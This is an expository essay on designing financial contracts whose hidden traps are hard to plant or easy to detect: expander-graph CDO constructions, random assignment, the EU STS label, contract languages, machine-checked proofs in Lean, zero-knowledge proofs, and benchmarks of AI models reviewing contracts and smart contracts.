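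But suppose the seller of the 10,000 products reported its million asset classes in groups of 100. If the lemon classes were scattered at random, each group would contain about one lemon class and 99 sound ones. The excess from a 100-product trap would then fall from 3.3 standard deviations to about 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from random variation, so even a buyer with the complete list of products could do little better than guess.

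## Contract forms that limit what can be hidden

A regulator who can't search a seller's portfolio for traps could instead tell the seller how to build it. Finding a cluster in an arbitrary portfolio may be infeasible, but checking that a portfolio matches a published design only requires comparing two lists. For 10,000 products with 10,000 assets each, the lists have 100 million entries, which a laptop can compare in seconds. Whoever writes the design has the hard task of showing that it is safe, but only has to do so once.

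### A published graph

Zuckerman proposed a design of this kind in 2011 and finished the paper in 2019. A public graph determines which positions belong to each product, and the seller chooses only which asset goes in each position. The seller may still know which assets are lemons and place them as harmfully as possible, so the design needs a graph for which their placement hardly matters.

Suppose nine loans, each due to pay $1, sit in a square grid with A, B and C in the top row, D, E and F in the middle, and G, H and I at the bottom. Each row, column and diagonal is a product, and there are six diagonals, counting those that wrap around the edges (such as B, F and G). That makes 12 products of three loans, and each loan appears in four of them. Products can share a loan if they hold credit default swaps on it.

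Any two loans appear together in exactly one product. Therefore, wherever a seller places two lemons, one product contains both, six contain one, and five contain none.

Suppose a seller has three lemons, good loans always pay, lemons pay nothing, and each product has a senior tranche that receives the first $2. If the lemons are A, B and C, one product contains all three and its senior tranche loses $2. If they are A, B and D, three products contain two lemons each and their senior tranches lose $3 in total. So by choosing which loans are lemons, the seller can change the investors' payments by $1, out of a possible $24.

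Without a published graph, the seller could make four identical products from A, B and C, four from D, E and F, and four from G, H and I. Senior investors would then lose $8 if the lemons were at A, B and C, but nothing if they were at A, D and G.

The grid is a small expander graph, a network where every small set of nodes has many distinct neighbours. Suppose there are *n* assets and *m* products, each asset appears in *d* products, and ℓ assets are lemons. A product is a unique neighbour of a set of assets if it contains exactly one of them. Zuckerman needs a strong form of expansion, in which every set of up to ℓ assets has at least (*d* − Δ) unique neighbours per asset, for some Δ much smaller than *d*.

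The lemons have *d*ℓ links to products. At least (*d* − Δ)ℓ of these lead to products with a single lemon, and every such product loses the same amount, so most of the losses stay the same when the seller moves the lemons. Only the remaining links, at most Δℓ of them, can make a difference. Each can change a tranche's expected payment by at most δ, the gap between the average payments of a good asset and a lemon.

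For the tranche that runs from *a* to *b*, moving the lemons can therefore change the total expected payment by at most

Δℓδ / (*m*(*b* − *a*))

as a share of the most that all these tranches could pay. Without any condition on the graph, the limit is *d*ℓδ / (*m*(*b* − *a*)), because turning ℓ good assets into lemons costs all the products together only *d*ℓδ. In the grid with three lemons, *d* is 4 and Δ is 2, so the limit falls from 50% to 25%. The actual change is about 4%.

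Zuckerman calls a set of CDOs pseudorandom if moving the lemons can change the tranches' value by no more than a small share of its maximum. A dishonest seller can then add little to the lemon cost that buyers would bear anyway. Sellers might voluntarily adopt such a set to attract buyers, which would let honest sellers show that they had not set a trap.

The theorem also holds when recessions or any number of other shared factors affect the assets, as long as the assets are independent once those factors are known. Lemons can sometimes pay, but for any given amount, they must be no more likely than good assets to pay at least that much. If this condition fails, a weaker bound applies, with δ replaced by the average payment of a good asset. If good assets pay 95 cents on average and lemons pay 85, the weaker bound is 9.5 times as large.

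### What the guarantee is worth for a large portfolio

Almost all random graphs are excellent expanders, but nobody knows a feasible way to certify that a particular one is. Zuckerman therefore starts from an explicit construction based on error-correcting codes and adjusts it so that every product holds the same number of assets. The designer chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and the construction gives

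Δ = 2(2*d*)^α × log_*d*(*n*) × log_*d*(*m*).

The guarantee covers up to (Δ*m*/8*d*³)^α lemons. Converting to unique neighbours doubles the error, so it improves on the trivial limit only if 2Δ is less than *d*.

In the earlier portfolio with a million asset classes and 10,000 products, each class appears in 100 products. The two logarithms are 3 and 2, so Δ is 12 × 200^α and the number of lemons covered is (Δ/800)^α.

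| α | Δ | Lemon classes covered | Guaranteed limit compared with the trivial one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45 | none | 0.9 times |
| 0.5 | 170 | none | 3.4 times |
| 0.8 | 832 | 1 | 17 times |
| 1 | 2,400 | 3 | 48 times |

To cover even one lemon, Δ must be at least 800, but to improve on the trivial limit, it must be below 50. The guarantee therefore gives no useful limit for this portfolio, which has 10,000 lemon classes. If there are at least as many assets as products, the formula covers 100 lemons and improves on the trivial limit only with more than a trillion products.

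Even a perfect graph could lower the trivial limit by only 1% in this case. The lemon classes have a million links to only 10,000 products, an average of 100 per product, so they can't have more than one unique neighbour each. Zuckerman acknowledges the underlying restriction that each asset must appear in few enough products that the number of lemons times *d* is smaller than the number of products.

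Newer expanders may suit portfolios of other shapes. Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Sided Lossless Expanders in the Unbalanced Setting*, prove strong expansion in both directions for explicit graphs with far more nodes on one side than the other, as when assets far outnumber products. *Unique-neighbor Expanders with Better Expansion for Polynomial-sized Sets* (2024) allows more choice in the number of links at each node. Both results describe how graphs behave as they grow, so someone would have to work out the constants before a regulator could use them.

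Zuckerman also assumes only two types of asset, while a bank's good loans have many levels of risk. The theorem doesn't cover CDO-squareds, where a trap can do the most damage. If the nodes stand for classes of loans, the seller may still be able to choose which loan from each class goes into which product. A bank that knows which ten of its hundred Fresno loans are weakest could put those ten in the products it wants to fail, and the portfolio would still match the published graph.

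### Random assignment

A regulator could also publish a random graph without certifying it, but a seller who chooses where to place the assets could still do some harm. In the same portfolio, the seller could pick any 100 products and put the 10,000 lemon classes in the positions with the most links to those products. Each of the 100 would then contain about 440 lemons, and about 92 would fail. No test of the links could expose the seller, because the links would be the ones the regulator had published.

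| How the seller must assign assets | What the seller controls | Products expected to fail, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw that the seller cannot influence | Nothing | 228 |
| A published random graph | Which class goes in each position | About 300, using the method above |
| Any way it likes, and nobody runs a test | Everything | About 1,680 |

For a portfolio like this one, random assignment protects buyers better than the published expander graph does, because it prevents all of the damage rather than most of it. It has this advantage even though the expander construction comes with a proof and a random draw can always turn out badly.

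It is difficult to make sure that the draw is random. Zuckerman considers a rule that generates the assignment by applying a cryptographic function to the current time. The seller could try many different moments and use the most profitable one, or keep the moment fixed and rename the assets. Using a fixed sequence, such as the digits of π, prevents the seller from choosing the moment, but nobody can guarantee that the sequence will spread the lemons well, and the seller can still rename the assets.

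This kind of steering achieves very little in a large portfolio, but small deals are much easier to steer. Suppose a seller divides 20 loans, four of them lemons, into four products of five. A random draw puts all four lemons in the same product about once in 242 attempts, so a seller who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 98% chance of getting this result. A seller who can only rename the loans still has 20! ways to number them, or about 2 × 10^18.

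To prevent this, the regulator could make the seller file a numbered list of the loans, then use a random number that nobody knew at the time of filing. The US standards agency, NIST, has run a public "beacon" that publishes a new random number every minute. The filing could commit to using the number published at a particular minute the next day. Buyers would have to trust whoever runs the beacon, but if numbers from several independent beacons were combined, only one operator would have to be honest.

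The seller could still abandon the deal after a bad draw and file the same loans again. A public record of all filings would expose this, and the regulator could make the original draw binding. The seller could also exploit limits on what each product may contain. If a rule requires loans with a certain feature to stay together, and the seller knows that this feature is common among the lemons, the rule will cluster lemons together even if the draw is random. The regulator therefore has to examine the limits as well as the draw.

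### Payment rules that are harder to tip

Another approach is to restrict the payment rule instead of the assignment. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* points out that with some payment rules, a seller would need so many lemons that the known tests could find them.

One such rule takes 6,561 assets in groups of three. A group counts as paying if at least two of its members pay. The rule then combines the groups in threes in the same way, for eight levels in total, until one result remains. The seller needs 256 well-placed lemons to guarantee that the product fails. If each good asset has a 50% chance of defaulting, 81 lemons raise the chance of failure from 50% to at most 66%. In a product that fails when more than half its assets default, the same 81 lemons would raise it to about 84%.

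This product would be hard to sell, though. With such assets it fails half the time even without lemons, but investors buy senior tranches because they rarely fail. Two defaults in the same group also do more harm than two in different groups, which would be hard to explain to investors such as pension funds.

### The EU label and the Basel criteria

Existing standards restrict the types of asset and the payment terms but leave the assignment to the seller. Since 2019, a European securitisation that meets a list of conditions has been able to carry the label "simple, transparent and standardised" (STS). The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, has similar criteria for deals it calls "simple, transparent and comparable".

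The EU label requires all the loans in a pool to be of one type, such as car loans or home loans. None may be in default when the seller selects them, and no manager may trade them at its own discretion afterwards. The seller must provide at least five years of data on defaults among similar loans and have an outside party check a sample of the pool. Interest payments may not depend on complex formulas. Before setting the price, the seller must also give investors a model of how cash passes from the loans to each tranche, similar to the program that the SEC proposed and then left out of its rules.

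Both sets of criteria exclude re-pooling, and the EU has banned it in almost all new deals, whether or not they carry the label. Excluding re-pooling rules out CDO-squareds and would have disqualified the mortgage CDOs of 2006 and 2007.

Banks that buy labelled deals need less capital. The Basel standards set a minimum risk weight of 10% for the senior tranche of a qualifying deal, compared with 15% for other deals. A bank that must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least €0.8 million for a €100 million senior tranche of a qualifying deal, instead of €1.2 million.

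By 2025 sellers had used the EU label for hundreds of deals, but the European market was still smaller than before the 2008 crisis. The reform the EU provisionally agreed in October 2026 is meant to revive it. The modest take-up may be a poor measure of the label, since banks also have cheaper ways to raise money, such as deposits and bonds backed by loans that stay on their books.

A seller could meet all these conditions and still rig its deals as the tampering model describes, because the conditions apply to one deal at a time. A bank that sells 40 deals backed by car loans could put its weakest loans into four of them, and every deal would still contain one type of loan and follow a simple payment rule.

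### Contracts written in standard code

Computer scientists have also designed standard languages for payment terms. In 2000 Simon Peyton Jones, Jean-Marc Eber and Julian Seward described a language that builds financial contracts from about ten basic parts. One part means "receive one dollar", another reverses who pays whom, and others combine two contracts or let the holder choose between them.

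An option to buy a share for $50 on June 30, for example, is a choice on that date between two contracts. Under one, the holder pays $50 and receives the share, and under the other nothing happens. Every part has a rule for calculating its value. Two contracts together are worth the sum of their values, and a choice between them is worth the larger value at the time of choosing. If the share is equally likely to be worth $60 or $40 on June 30, the option will be worth $10 or nothing, so its expected payment is $5. Software can price a much longer contract by applying the same rules to each part.

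The language can also express contracts that are infeasible to price. A choice between contracts that themselves contain choices is a compound option, the type that Braverman and Pasricha proved hard to price. The language lets a payment depend on any observable number, so someone could write the factoring derivative in a few lines. A regulator who wanted every contract in the language to be easy to price would have to limit how deeply choices can be nested and publish a list of permitted observables.

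ACTUS, a standard prompted by the 2008 financial crisis, is more restrictive. It defines about 30 types of contract that cover most ordinary loans, bonds, swaps and options. Each type has a fixed list of terms and a published method for calculating its payments. Given the terms and a scenario for interest rates and defaults, a program can list every payment. A million 30-year mortgages with monthly payments produce 360 million payments per scenario, which a computer can easily calculate.

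The Common Domain Model, started by the derivatives industry body ISDA, is shared code that describes trades and the events that affect them, such as a payment or a change of owner. Two banks that use the same code should calculate the same payment, which reduces disputes over whether a term means "more than 15" or "15 or more". Firms can also use it to produce regulatory reports.

If firms kept records in a common format, a regulator could add up payments across firms and find loans that had been pledged twice. It could also enforce a ban on naked credit default swaps by comparing each firm's swaps on a borrower with what the firm has lent to that borrower. The EU has banned naked swaps on government debt since 2012, but not on corporate debt.

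Standard code doesn't specify which scenarios to run, though, so a seller's software could still design a contract around the regulator's test, as in the earlier example of the notes.

### Rules whose honesty a computer can check

Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, suggest a way to measure how much quality is lost by restricting a rule's form. The designer specifies the permitted form, writes a program that checks any rule in that form, and then measures how good the best permitted rule is. Brânzei and Procaccia apply this method to truthfulness, which is typically extremely hard to check for an arbitrary rule and can be undecidable.

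Their example is a town deciding where to put a public building on a road. Each resident reports where they live and wants the building as close as possible. Suppose three residents live at kilometres 0, 1 and 5. If the town builds at the average of the reports, the building goes at kilometre 2. The resident at kilometre 5 can claim to live at kilometre 14 and move the building to kilometre 5. If the town uses the middle report instead, the building goes at kilometre 1, and no lie by that resident can bring it closer.

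Brânzei and Procaccia require each rule to be a decision tree that compares pairs of reports ("is resident 1 further along the road than resident 2?") until it reaches an endpoint. The endpoint gives the location as a weighted average of the reports. For each resident and each pair of endpoints, the checker solves a small optimisation problem to see whether the resident could benefit from a lie that moves the result from one endpoint to the other. With 100 residents and 1,000 endpoints, that is about 400 million problems, which is a lot of work but feasible.

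The checker can't skip any endpoint. Brânzei and Procaccia prove this with a tree that always builds at resident 1's location, so nobody can gain by lying. They change one endpoint to use the average of all the reports. The new tree is not truthful, but a checker that missed that endpoint could not tell the two trees apart. A contract with a bad outcome in one rare case poses the same problem for anyone who checks only a sample of cases.

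The restriction rules out the best solution for a large town. The middle report always gives the shortest total distance, but finding it among 101 reports takes at least 50 comparisons, so the tree would need more than 10^15 endpoints. Small trees that don't use chance can produce a total distance that exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of residents.

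Allowing random choices removes nearly all of this loss. Choosing a resident at random and building at their location gives an average total distance less than twice the minimum. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that other small randomised trees can come as close to the minimum as the designer likes, for example within 1%, and a computer can still check that they are truthful. Requiring trees therefore barely worsens the results here, but only because the trees may include random choices. A regulator who banned random choices for simplicity would have made the results much worse.

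This example involves no payments, so it doesn't show that the same approach works for auctions. Brânzei and Procaccia leave open whether some class of auctions for combinations of items is both easy to check and nearly as good as the best possible auction. An answer would help with auctions designed by neural networks.

### What standard forms cost

Standard forms make it harder to tailor products to buyers. An insurer that already owns many Florida mortgages may want a product without any, but a random draw or a published graph will usually include some. The seller could run a separate draw for buyers who want no Florida loans. But if many buyers made such requests, each draw would cover fewer products, and the seller would have more influence over which loans entered which draw.

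Sellers can also meet the letter of a standard while defeating its purpose. Because the conditions are fixed, design software can search the deals they allow for the most profitable one. The EU label, for example, requires a pool to contain one type of loan, but software could fill a pool of car loans with loans on a single model whose resale price is about to fall. The capital reward adds to this danger, because a bank that buys a labelled deal holds less capital against losses. Regulators can add conditions as they discover such designs, but a longer list is harder to enforce.

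A common template can also spread one mistake to everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 contracts each have a 1% chance of containing a serious drafting error. If different lawyers write them independently, about ten will be faulty. If they all use one template, there will usually be no faulty contracts, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be faulty. More people will check a template than a single contract, so its chance of error should be lower. But an error would still affect all 1,000 contracts at once, and a bank that could survive ten faulty contracts might not survive 1,000.

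Something similar happened with Libor, an interest rate used to calculate payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. The standard terms covered a short interruption in publishing the rate, but not its permanent end. When regulators decided to phase it out, many contracts had no workable replacement rate, and in 2022 the US Congress passed a law to supply one. Standardisation also made part of the repair easier, because ISDA could write one amendment for derivatives, and thousands of firms adopted it by signing up once instead of renegotiating each contract.

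## Proofs that a contract has a stated property

A regulator could let sellers write contracts in any form but require every contract sold to come with a certificate, which is a short proof that a simple program can check. The seller, who designed the contract, then has to do the hard work of finding the proof. Computer scientists have used this idea, called proof-carrying code, since the 1990s for software from untrusted sources.

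A proof can cover every scenario, which a test cannot. In the earlier example, the bank's software designed a note that passed a test of eight scenarios but cut repayment when shares fell and interest rates rose together. Suppose the buyer demands a proof that the note repays in full unless shares fall by at least 20%, and never cuts the repayment by more than half. The bank's note would fail. Shares have an 8% chance of falling that far, so any note that passes loses at most $40 of its $1,000 on average, however many extra conditions the software adds. A buyer who pays $960 will at least break even on average.

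### One contract, from terms to verdict

Take the CDO of 100 mortgages whose senior tranche receives the first $85,000. The seller files the waterfall as a program. If the borrowers pay *x* in total, it pays:

- min(*x*, 85,000) to senior investors
- min(*x*, 95,000) − min(*x*, 85,000) to middle investors
- min(*x*, 100,000) − min(*x*, 95,000) to junior investors

The regulator requires a proof that, for every non-negative *x*, these payments never add up to more than *x*. The seller's proof adds the three lines. The terms with 85,000 and 95,000 cancel, which leaves min(*x*, 100,000). This is never more than *x*, because the smaller of two numbers is never more than either of them. The checker confirms that each step follows from a permitted rule and accepts the certificate.

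Suppose the program also splits each tranche equally among three investors and rounds every payment up to the next cent. A tranche due $100 then pays $33.34 three times, or $100.02 in total. The property is now false, so the seller can't get a certificate without fixing the rounding.

A contract that runs for years needs a proof that the property holds at the start and that no event can break it. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, proved that the balances in a program that records who owns a digital token add up to the total supply when the program starts, and still do after every successful transaction.

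The proof is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) points out that this makes it safe to accept proofs from an AI model, however unpredictable the model's attempts are. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, so buyers don't have to trust just one.

Shortcuts can weaken this protection. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how Lean accepted a bogus proof of the theorem. The proof used an option that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it in the kernel, and a bug made the compiled code disagree with Lean's own definitions. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, and the list for this proof showed the option. A regulator would therefore need to publish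 which assumptions it allows.

### Properties that have no short proof

Anyone who finds a booby trap can easily prove that it exists, but in general there is probably no short proof that a portfolio contains none. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* relates this to the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can feasibly check. coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. The question of whether a portfolio contains a group of a given size with at least a given number of links is in NP, because the group itself proves a "yes". The question is also NP-hard, so if every "no" to it had a short proof, every "no" to any NP question would have one too. NP and coNP would then be identical, which most computer scientists believe is false.

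Some portfolios may still have a short proof that they contain no trap, because semidefinite programming gives an upper limit on the number of links, which a buyer can check. For the earlier portfolio with a million asset classes, the limit for 100 products and 10,000 classes is roughly 100,000 links. A trap with 600 lemons in each of 100 products has only 60,000 links, which is below that limit. An honest portfolio almost certainly contains no such trap, but this method can't prove it.

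The seller has to plan for the proof when designing the contract, as Zuckerman does with expander graphs. For payment rules, this might mean avoiding open-ended loops and stating how to round every amount.

This regime needs only a tool that checks proofs, so Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle than it seems. However, some harmless contracts would never reach the market because nobody could find a proof for them.

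### Smart contracts and cheaper proofs

Most practical experience with these proofs comes from smart contracts, programs on blockchains such as Ethereum that hold and transfer money automatically. Anyone can interact with them, so mistakes are expensive. According to *Neuroforger* (2026), errors in the programs' logic account for the vast majority of losses from real attacks.

AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. In 2026, *Goedel-Code-Prover* completed 62.3% of 77 tasks that involved proving programs correct in Lean, while another model had reached 7.8% in an earlier published evaluation. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) found that language models did far better on small proofs than on large ones.

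Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou used AI agents to prove that 35 real smart contracts met their specifications. The proofs for the nine contracts they measured in detail took six to 35 hours each, and the agents completed four of these proofs from the initial instructions alone. When one contract's source code changed, an agent repaired its proof in under two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original proof.

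*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) presents proofs that AI agents wrote, under Baek's direction, about eight programs already running on Ethereum. The work took 15 days, about $235 in AI subscriptions and 60 to 75 hours of Baek's time. If Baek's time is assumed to cost $200 an hour, the total is less than $2,000 a program, not counting the previous months Baek spent building the tools. Unlike many of Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's proofs, Baek's do not use the option that let the bogus Fermat proof through.

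One of the eight programs, WETH9, holds about 2.16 million ether for its users. Baek proved that it never owes users more than it holds, and that an ordinary user's valid withdrawal will succeed. Both results depend on conditions that Baek has not yet checked against all the live program's records.

A certificate also needs to cover the program that actually runs. In July 2023 attackers took tens of millions of dollars from pools on Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. The source code gave several functions one shared lock, so that nobody could start one while another was half finished, but a faulty compiler gave each function its own lock. Baek notes that a proof about the source code would have missed this error.

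Even a proof about the right program doesn't cover the software that runs the program. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression program, to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing the converted program with random inputs. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the program's own code but found one in the Lean software that runs it.

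Researchers have also proved some financial theorems in Lean. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) covers a basic result about markets with a single trading period. Ignoring interest, nobody can make a riskless profit if and only if some set of positive probabilities makes every asset's price equal to its expected payment. This falls far short of certifying a real CDO, but it shows that a computer can check statements about prices as well as payments.

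### Certificates for learned auctions

Neural networks are harder to certify because they have no clauses to reason about one by one. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* addressed this for RegretNet, whose auctions should leave bidders with almost nothing to gain by lying. It described each network exactly as a set of equations with yes-or-no variables, then used a solver to find the lie that would gain a bidder the most. The usual step-by-step search had found only about 60% to 80% of that gain on average.

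To make this possible, the researchers had to replace the network's function for dividing items among bidders, because the equations could not represent it exactly. In one version, they also removed a built-in guarantee that nobody pays more than their winnings are worth. With one bidder and two items, this cut the average solving time from 7.2 seconds to 0.03 seconds, but about 5% of bidders then paid slightly too much.

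Each certificate covers only one set of valuations, and the researchers checked 1,000 random sets for their main auctions. A buyer would know the exact gain from lying for those sets but could miss a rare set where the gain was much larger. Larger auctions take longer to check. With two bidders and three items, each set took an average of 161 seconds.

### Proving something about hidden terms

A seller who doesn't want to publish a contract's terms can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a stated property. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped, and you both repeat this 20 times. If the balls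 were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If you are right every time, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but doesn't learn which ball is red.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) apply such proofs to auctions and contracts in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, earlier titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*. They tell the story of Goethe, who gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a poem and invited a publisher to make an offer, only for the lawyer to leak the price. They use cryptography in place of the lawyer.

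In their simplest example, a seller commits to a hidden price by writing it in binary and sending one number for each digit. Suppose the public numbers 2 and 3 stand for the digits 0 and 1. The seller raises the matching public number to a secret power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder. If the seller sends 9, the buyer can't tell which digit it hides, because both 2^5 (32) and 3^2 (9) leave a remainder of 9. The seller can reveal the digit later by disclosing the power.

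With numbers this small, a dishonest seller could work out both powers and decide later which digit to reveal. There is no publicly known feasible way to do this on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough.

The seller can also prove facts about the hidden digits, for example that the price is higher than the buyer's offer. Canetti and colleagues extend this to any set of rules and any property of those rules that the seller has a proof of. An employer could commit to the $26 bonus in the earlier example and prove that it is more than $25, which is enough to make hard work worthwhile. The worker would learn the exact amount only when the employer paid it.

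A bank could use this method to keep its payment formula secret while proving that payments never exceed the cash received. It could also prove that a portfolio followed a public random draw without revealing which loans were in it. But the bank needs an ordinary proof first, so the method doesn't help an honest seller who can't prove that a portfolio contains no trap.

Choosing the right property also matters more when the contract is secret. Someone who reads a public contract may notice an odd clause that no required property covers, but a buyer of a hidden contract learns only that the stated property holds. Canetti and colleagues say that it is often unclear exactly what to prove, and that this is a main difficulty in applying zero-knowledge proofs.

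### Correct proofs of bad contracts

A contract that keeps all the borrowers' money and pays investors nothing satisfies the rule that payments never exceed cash, so its certificate would be valid. The newsletter Computer Things gives a shorter example, a "provably correct" function called "inc" that subtracts one from a number instead of adding one.

A costlier example is Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2022 the security firm Certora proved that users' shares in certain Balancer pools could never add up to more than the total issued, and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets. In November 2025 attackers drained more than $100 million from Balancer, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

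Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the program rounded down the amount a customer was taking, and so charged slightly too little. The programmers had written in a code comment that they expected the effect to be minimal. Rounding 1,000,000.9 units down to 1,000,000 hardly matters, but rounding 1.9 down to 1 almost halves the amount. The attackers shrank the pools so that the rounding mattered, then profited from it.

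Certora's proofs covered total balances, not individual trades. Certora later identified two properties that would have caught the error. Swapping one token for another and back should never make a profit, and no transaction should reduce the value of a share.

False data and wrong assumptions cause the same kind of problem. For example, the seller of the 100-mortgage CDO might prove that senior investors will receive at least $84,800 on average by assuming that each loan has a 10% chance of default and that defaults are independent.

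| What is true of the loans | Average payment to senior investors |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of default, independent | $84,900 |
| 15% chance of default, because the loan records are false | $83,600 |
| 10% chance on average, but 46% in a recession and 6% otherwise | $81,900 |

The last row assumes a 10% chance of recession, and its expected loss is about 40 times what the seller's model predicts, although the average default rate is the same. The proof is correct in all three cases because it shows only what follows from the seller's assumptions.

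A smart contract has the same weakness when it relies on outside information. In April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the contract did what its designers intended. The attacker had compromised the one outside service the contract relied on to confirm messages.

### Who should write the specification

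Sellers understand their contracts best, but they would choose properties that those contracts already have. Buyers know what they need, such as income in a particular year, but few pension funds employ anyone who can write it in Lean. A regulator could publish a minimum list for everyone and let buyers add to it. Besides the limit on total payments, the list might require that:

- every dollar received goes to someone named in the contract
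- no investor receives less when borrowers pay more
- nobody can change the payment rules after the sale

The contract that lets someone keep all the money would fail unless it named that party. A seller could still name itself and take most of the cash as a fee, so the list of required properties would also need a limit on fees. The regulator would have to keep adding properties as design software found more gaps. For assumptions about the loans, the regulator could require an outside check of the records and a second proof that allows for a recession.

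AI can draft specifications, but someone still has to check what they mean, which Baek found harder than getting the proofs. The AI agents wrote both the statements and the proofs, and Baek read the statements without fully tracing every definition. One early version could have checked a withdrawal from a trading pool against the wrong balances. Baek and the agents corrected it, but Baek knows of no satisfactory way to rule out similar mistakes.

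As a partial safeguard, the regulator could keep a collection of deliberately bad contracts and test the specification on them. The collection could include a contract that pays nothing, one that rounds in the wrong direction and one that takes an enormous fee. If any of them could earn a certificate, the specification would need another property before the regulator used it on real contracts.

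## AI reviewers of AI-written contracts

Many contracts will come without any proof, so buyers and regulators will still have to look for flaws. AI systems can do much of the reading. Whether a buyer's AI can find a flaw that a seller's AI has put into a contract depends on why the flaw is hard to find.

### Skill, computing power and infeasibility

A better reader is enough to catch some flaws. For example, a more capable model is more likely to notice a loophole like the one in J. Crew's loan agreement.

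Other reviewers, like the buyer of the three-layer compound option, know what to calculate but lack the computing power to do it. That buyer could rent more machines or use an AI system to find a more efficient method.

More skill and more machines don't help a reviewer with the factoring derivative, or with a trap in a CDO portfolio large enough for the dense subgraph assumption to hold. The reviewer would need a better algorithm. AI systems sometimes find better algorithms, as they did for 3-SAT in October 2026, but the seller's AI might find one first.

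Published tests of AI reviewers mostly measure skill.

### Tests on ordinary contracts

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 models 4,128 questions about 102 commercial contracts, such as what the renewal term was. For about 70% of the questions, the contract had no relevant clause. The best model, GPT 4.1 mini, scored 0.644 on a scale that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Its scores imply that it found about 70% of the relevant clauses in full. For every three it found, it also reported about two when the contract had no relevant clause.

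AI reviewers find clauses more easily than they notice flaws in them. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts, including contradictions, missing terms and conflicts with US law. On one set of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flawed contracts, but only about half of those it flagged had a flaw. These figures imply that it also flagged around 95% of the sound contracts and was slightly less accurate overall than random guessing.

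False alarms matter most when serious flaws are rare. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 contracts, and 100 of them have a serious flaw. A reviewer that catches 90% of the flawed contracts and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. At Gemini's rate of false alarms, the regulator would have to examine more than 9,000 contracts by other means.

These were mostly small or older models. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on model contracts that the Japanese government publishes with an official commentary. The model received one clause from the other side's draft and had to list the risks to its client. Over 93 clauses, it covered 47.5% of the points in checklists based on the commentary. When it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms, it met 97.8% of the requirements. Opus also graded the answers, so both figures may be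 too high.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the drafter works from a list of terms to include, while the reviewer has to think of the risks unaided. A buyer's AI has the same disadvantage when it doesn't know what the seller's AI was trying to achieve.

A reviewer can also miss a flaw because of how the buyer divides the work. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions between distant sections of four documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence. In the licence, one section capped a party's liability and another removed the cap for data breaches. Nine capable models missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions when one copy read the whole document, and 74% to 100% when Fukui split each document among five copies and combined their reports.

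The instructions to the five copies named sections that didn't match the documents, so Fukui corrected them and retested one model. It found 87.5% of the contradictions when it worked alone and 15% when the documents were split among five copies. Pension funds have the same problem if each tests only its own CDOs for a trap.

Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning missed the fewest contradictions when split, but it also raised the most false alarms. It reported at least one contradiction in 6 of 24 reviews of documents that had none.

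### Finding and repairing flaws in smart contracts

Smart contracts offer a clearer test, because losses often reveal which flaws were real. In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a collection of 120 known flaws from 40 software projects. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software on it. The best, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 of the flaws (47.5%).

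Most of these flaws were public before the models' release, so the models' training data may have described them. Peng and colleagues therefore added 22 real incidents that happened after the release. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases on which it was graded. All or nearly all of the models tested found the same six of the 22 flaws, and no model found any of another four. The hardest cases typically involved several interacting contracts.

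The benchmark's listed answers can also be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reported that at least four flaws listed as highly severe in EVMbench would do no harm in practice. Removing four would raise the best score to 49% at most. The larger problem is that both tests count the flaws a model finds but not its false alarms, so a model that flagged every line would get a perfect score. Newer models probably find more flaws, but a higher detection rate would still need to be reported with a false-alarm rate.

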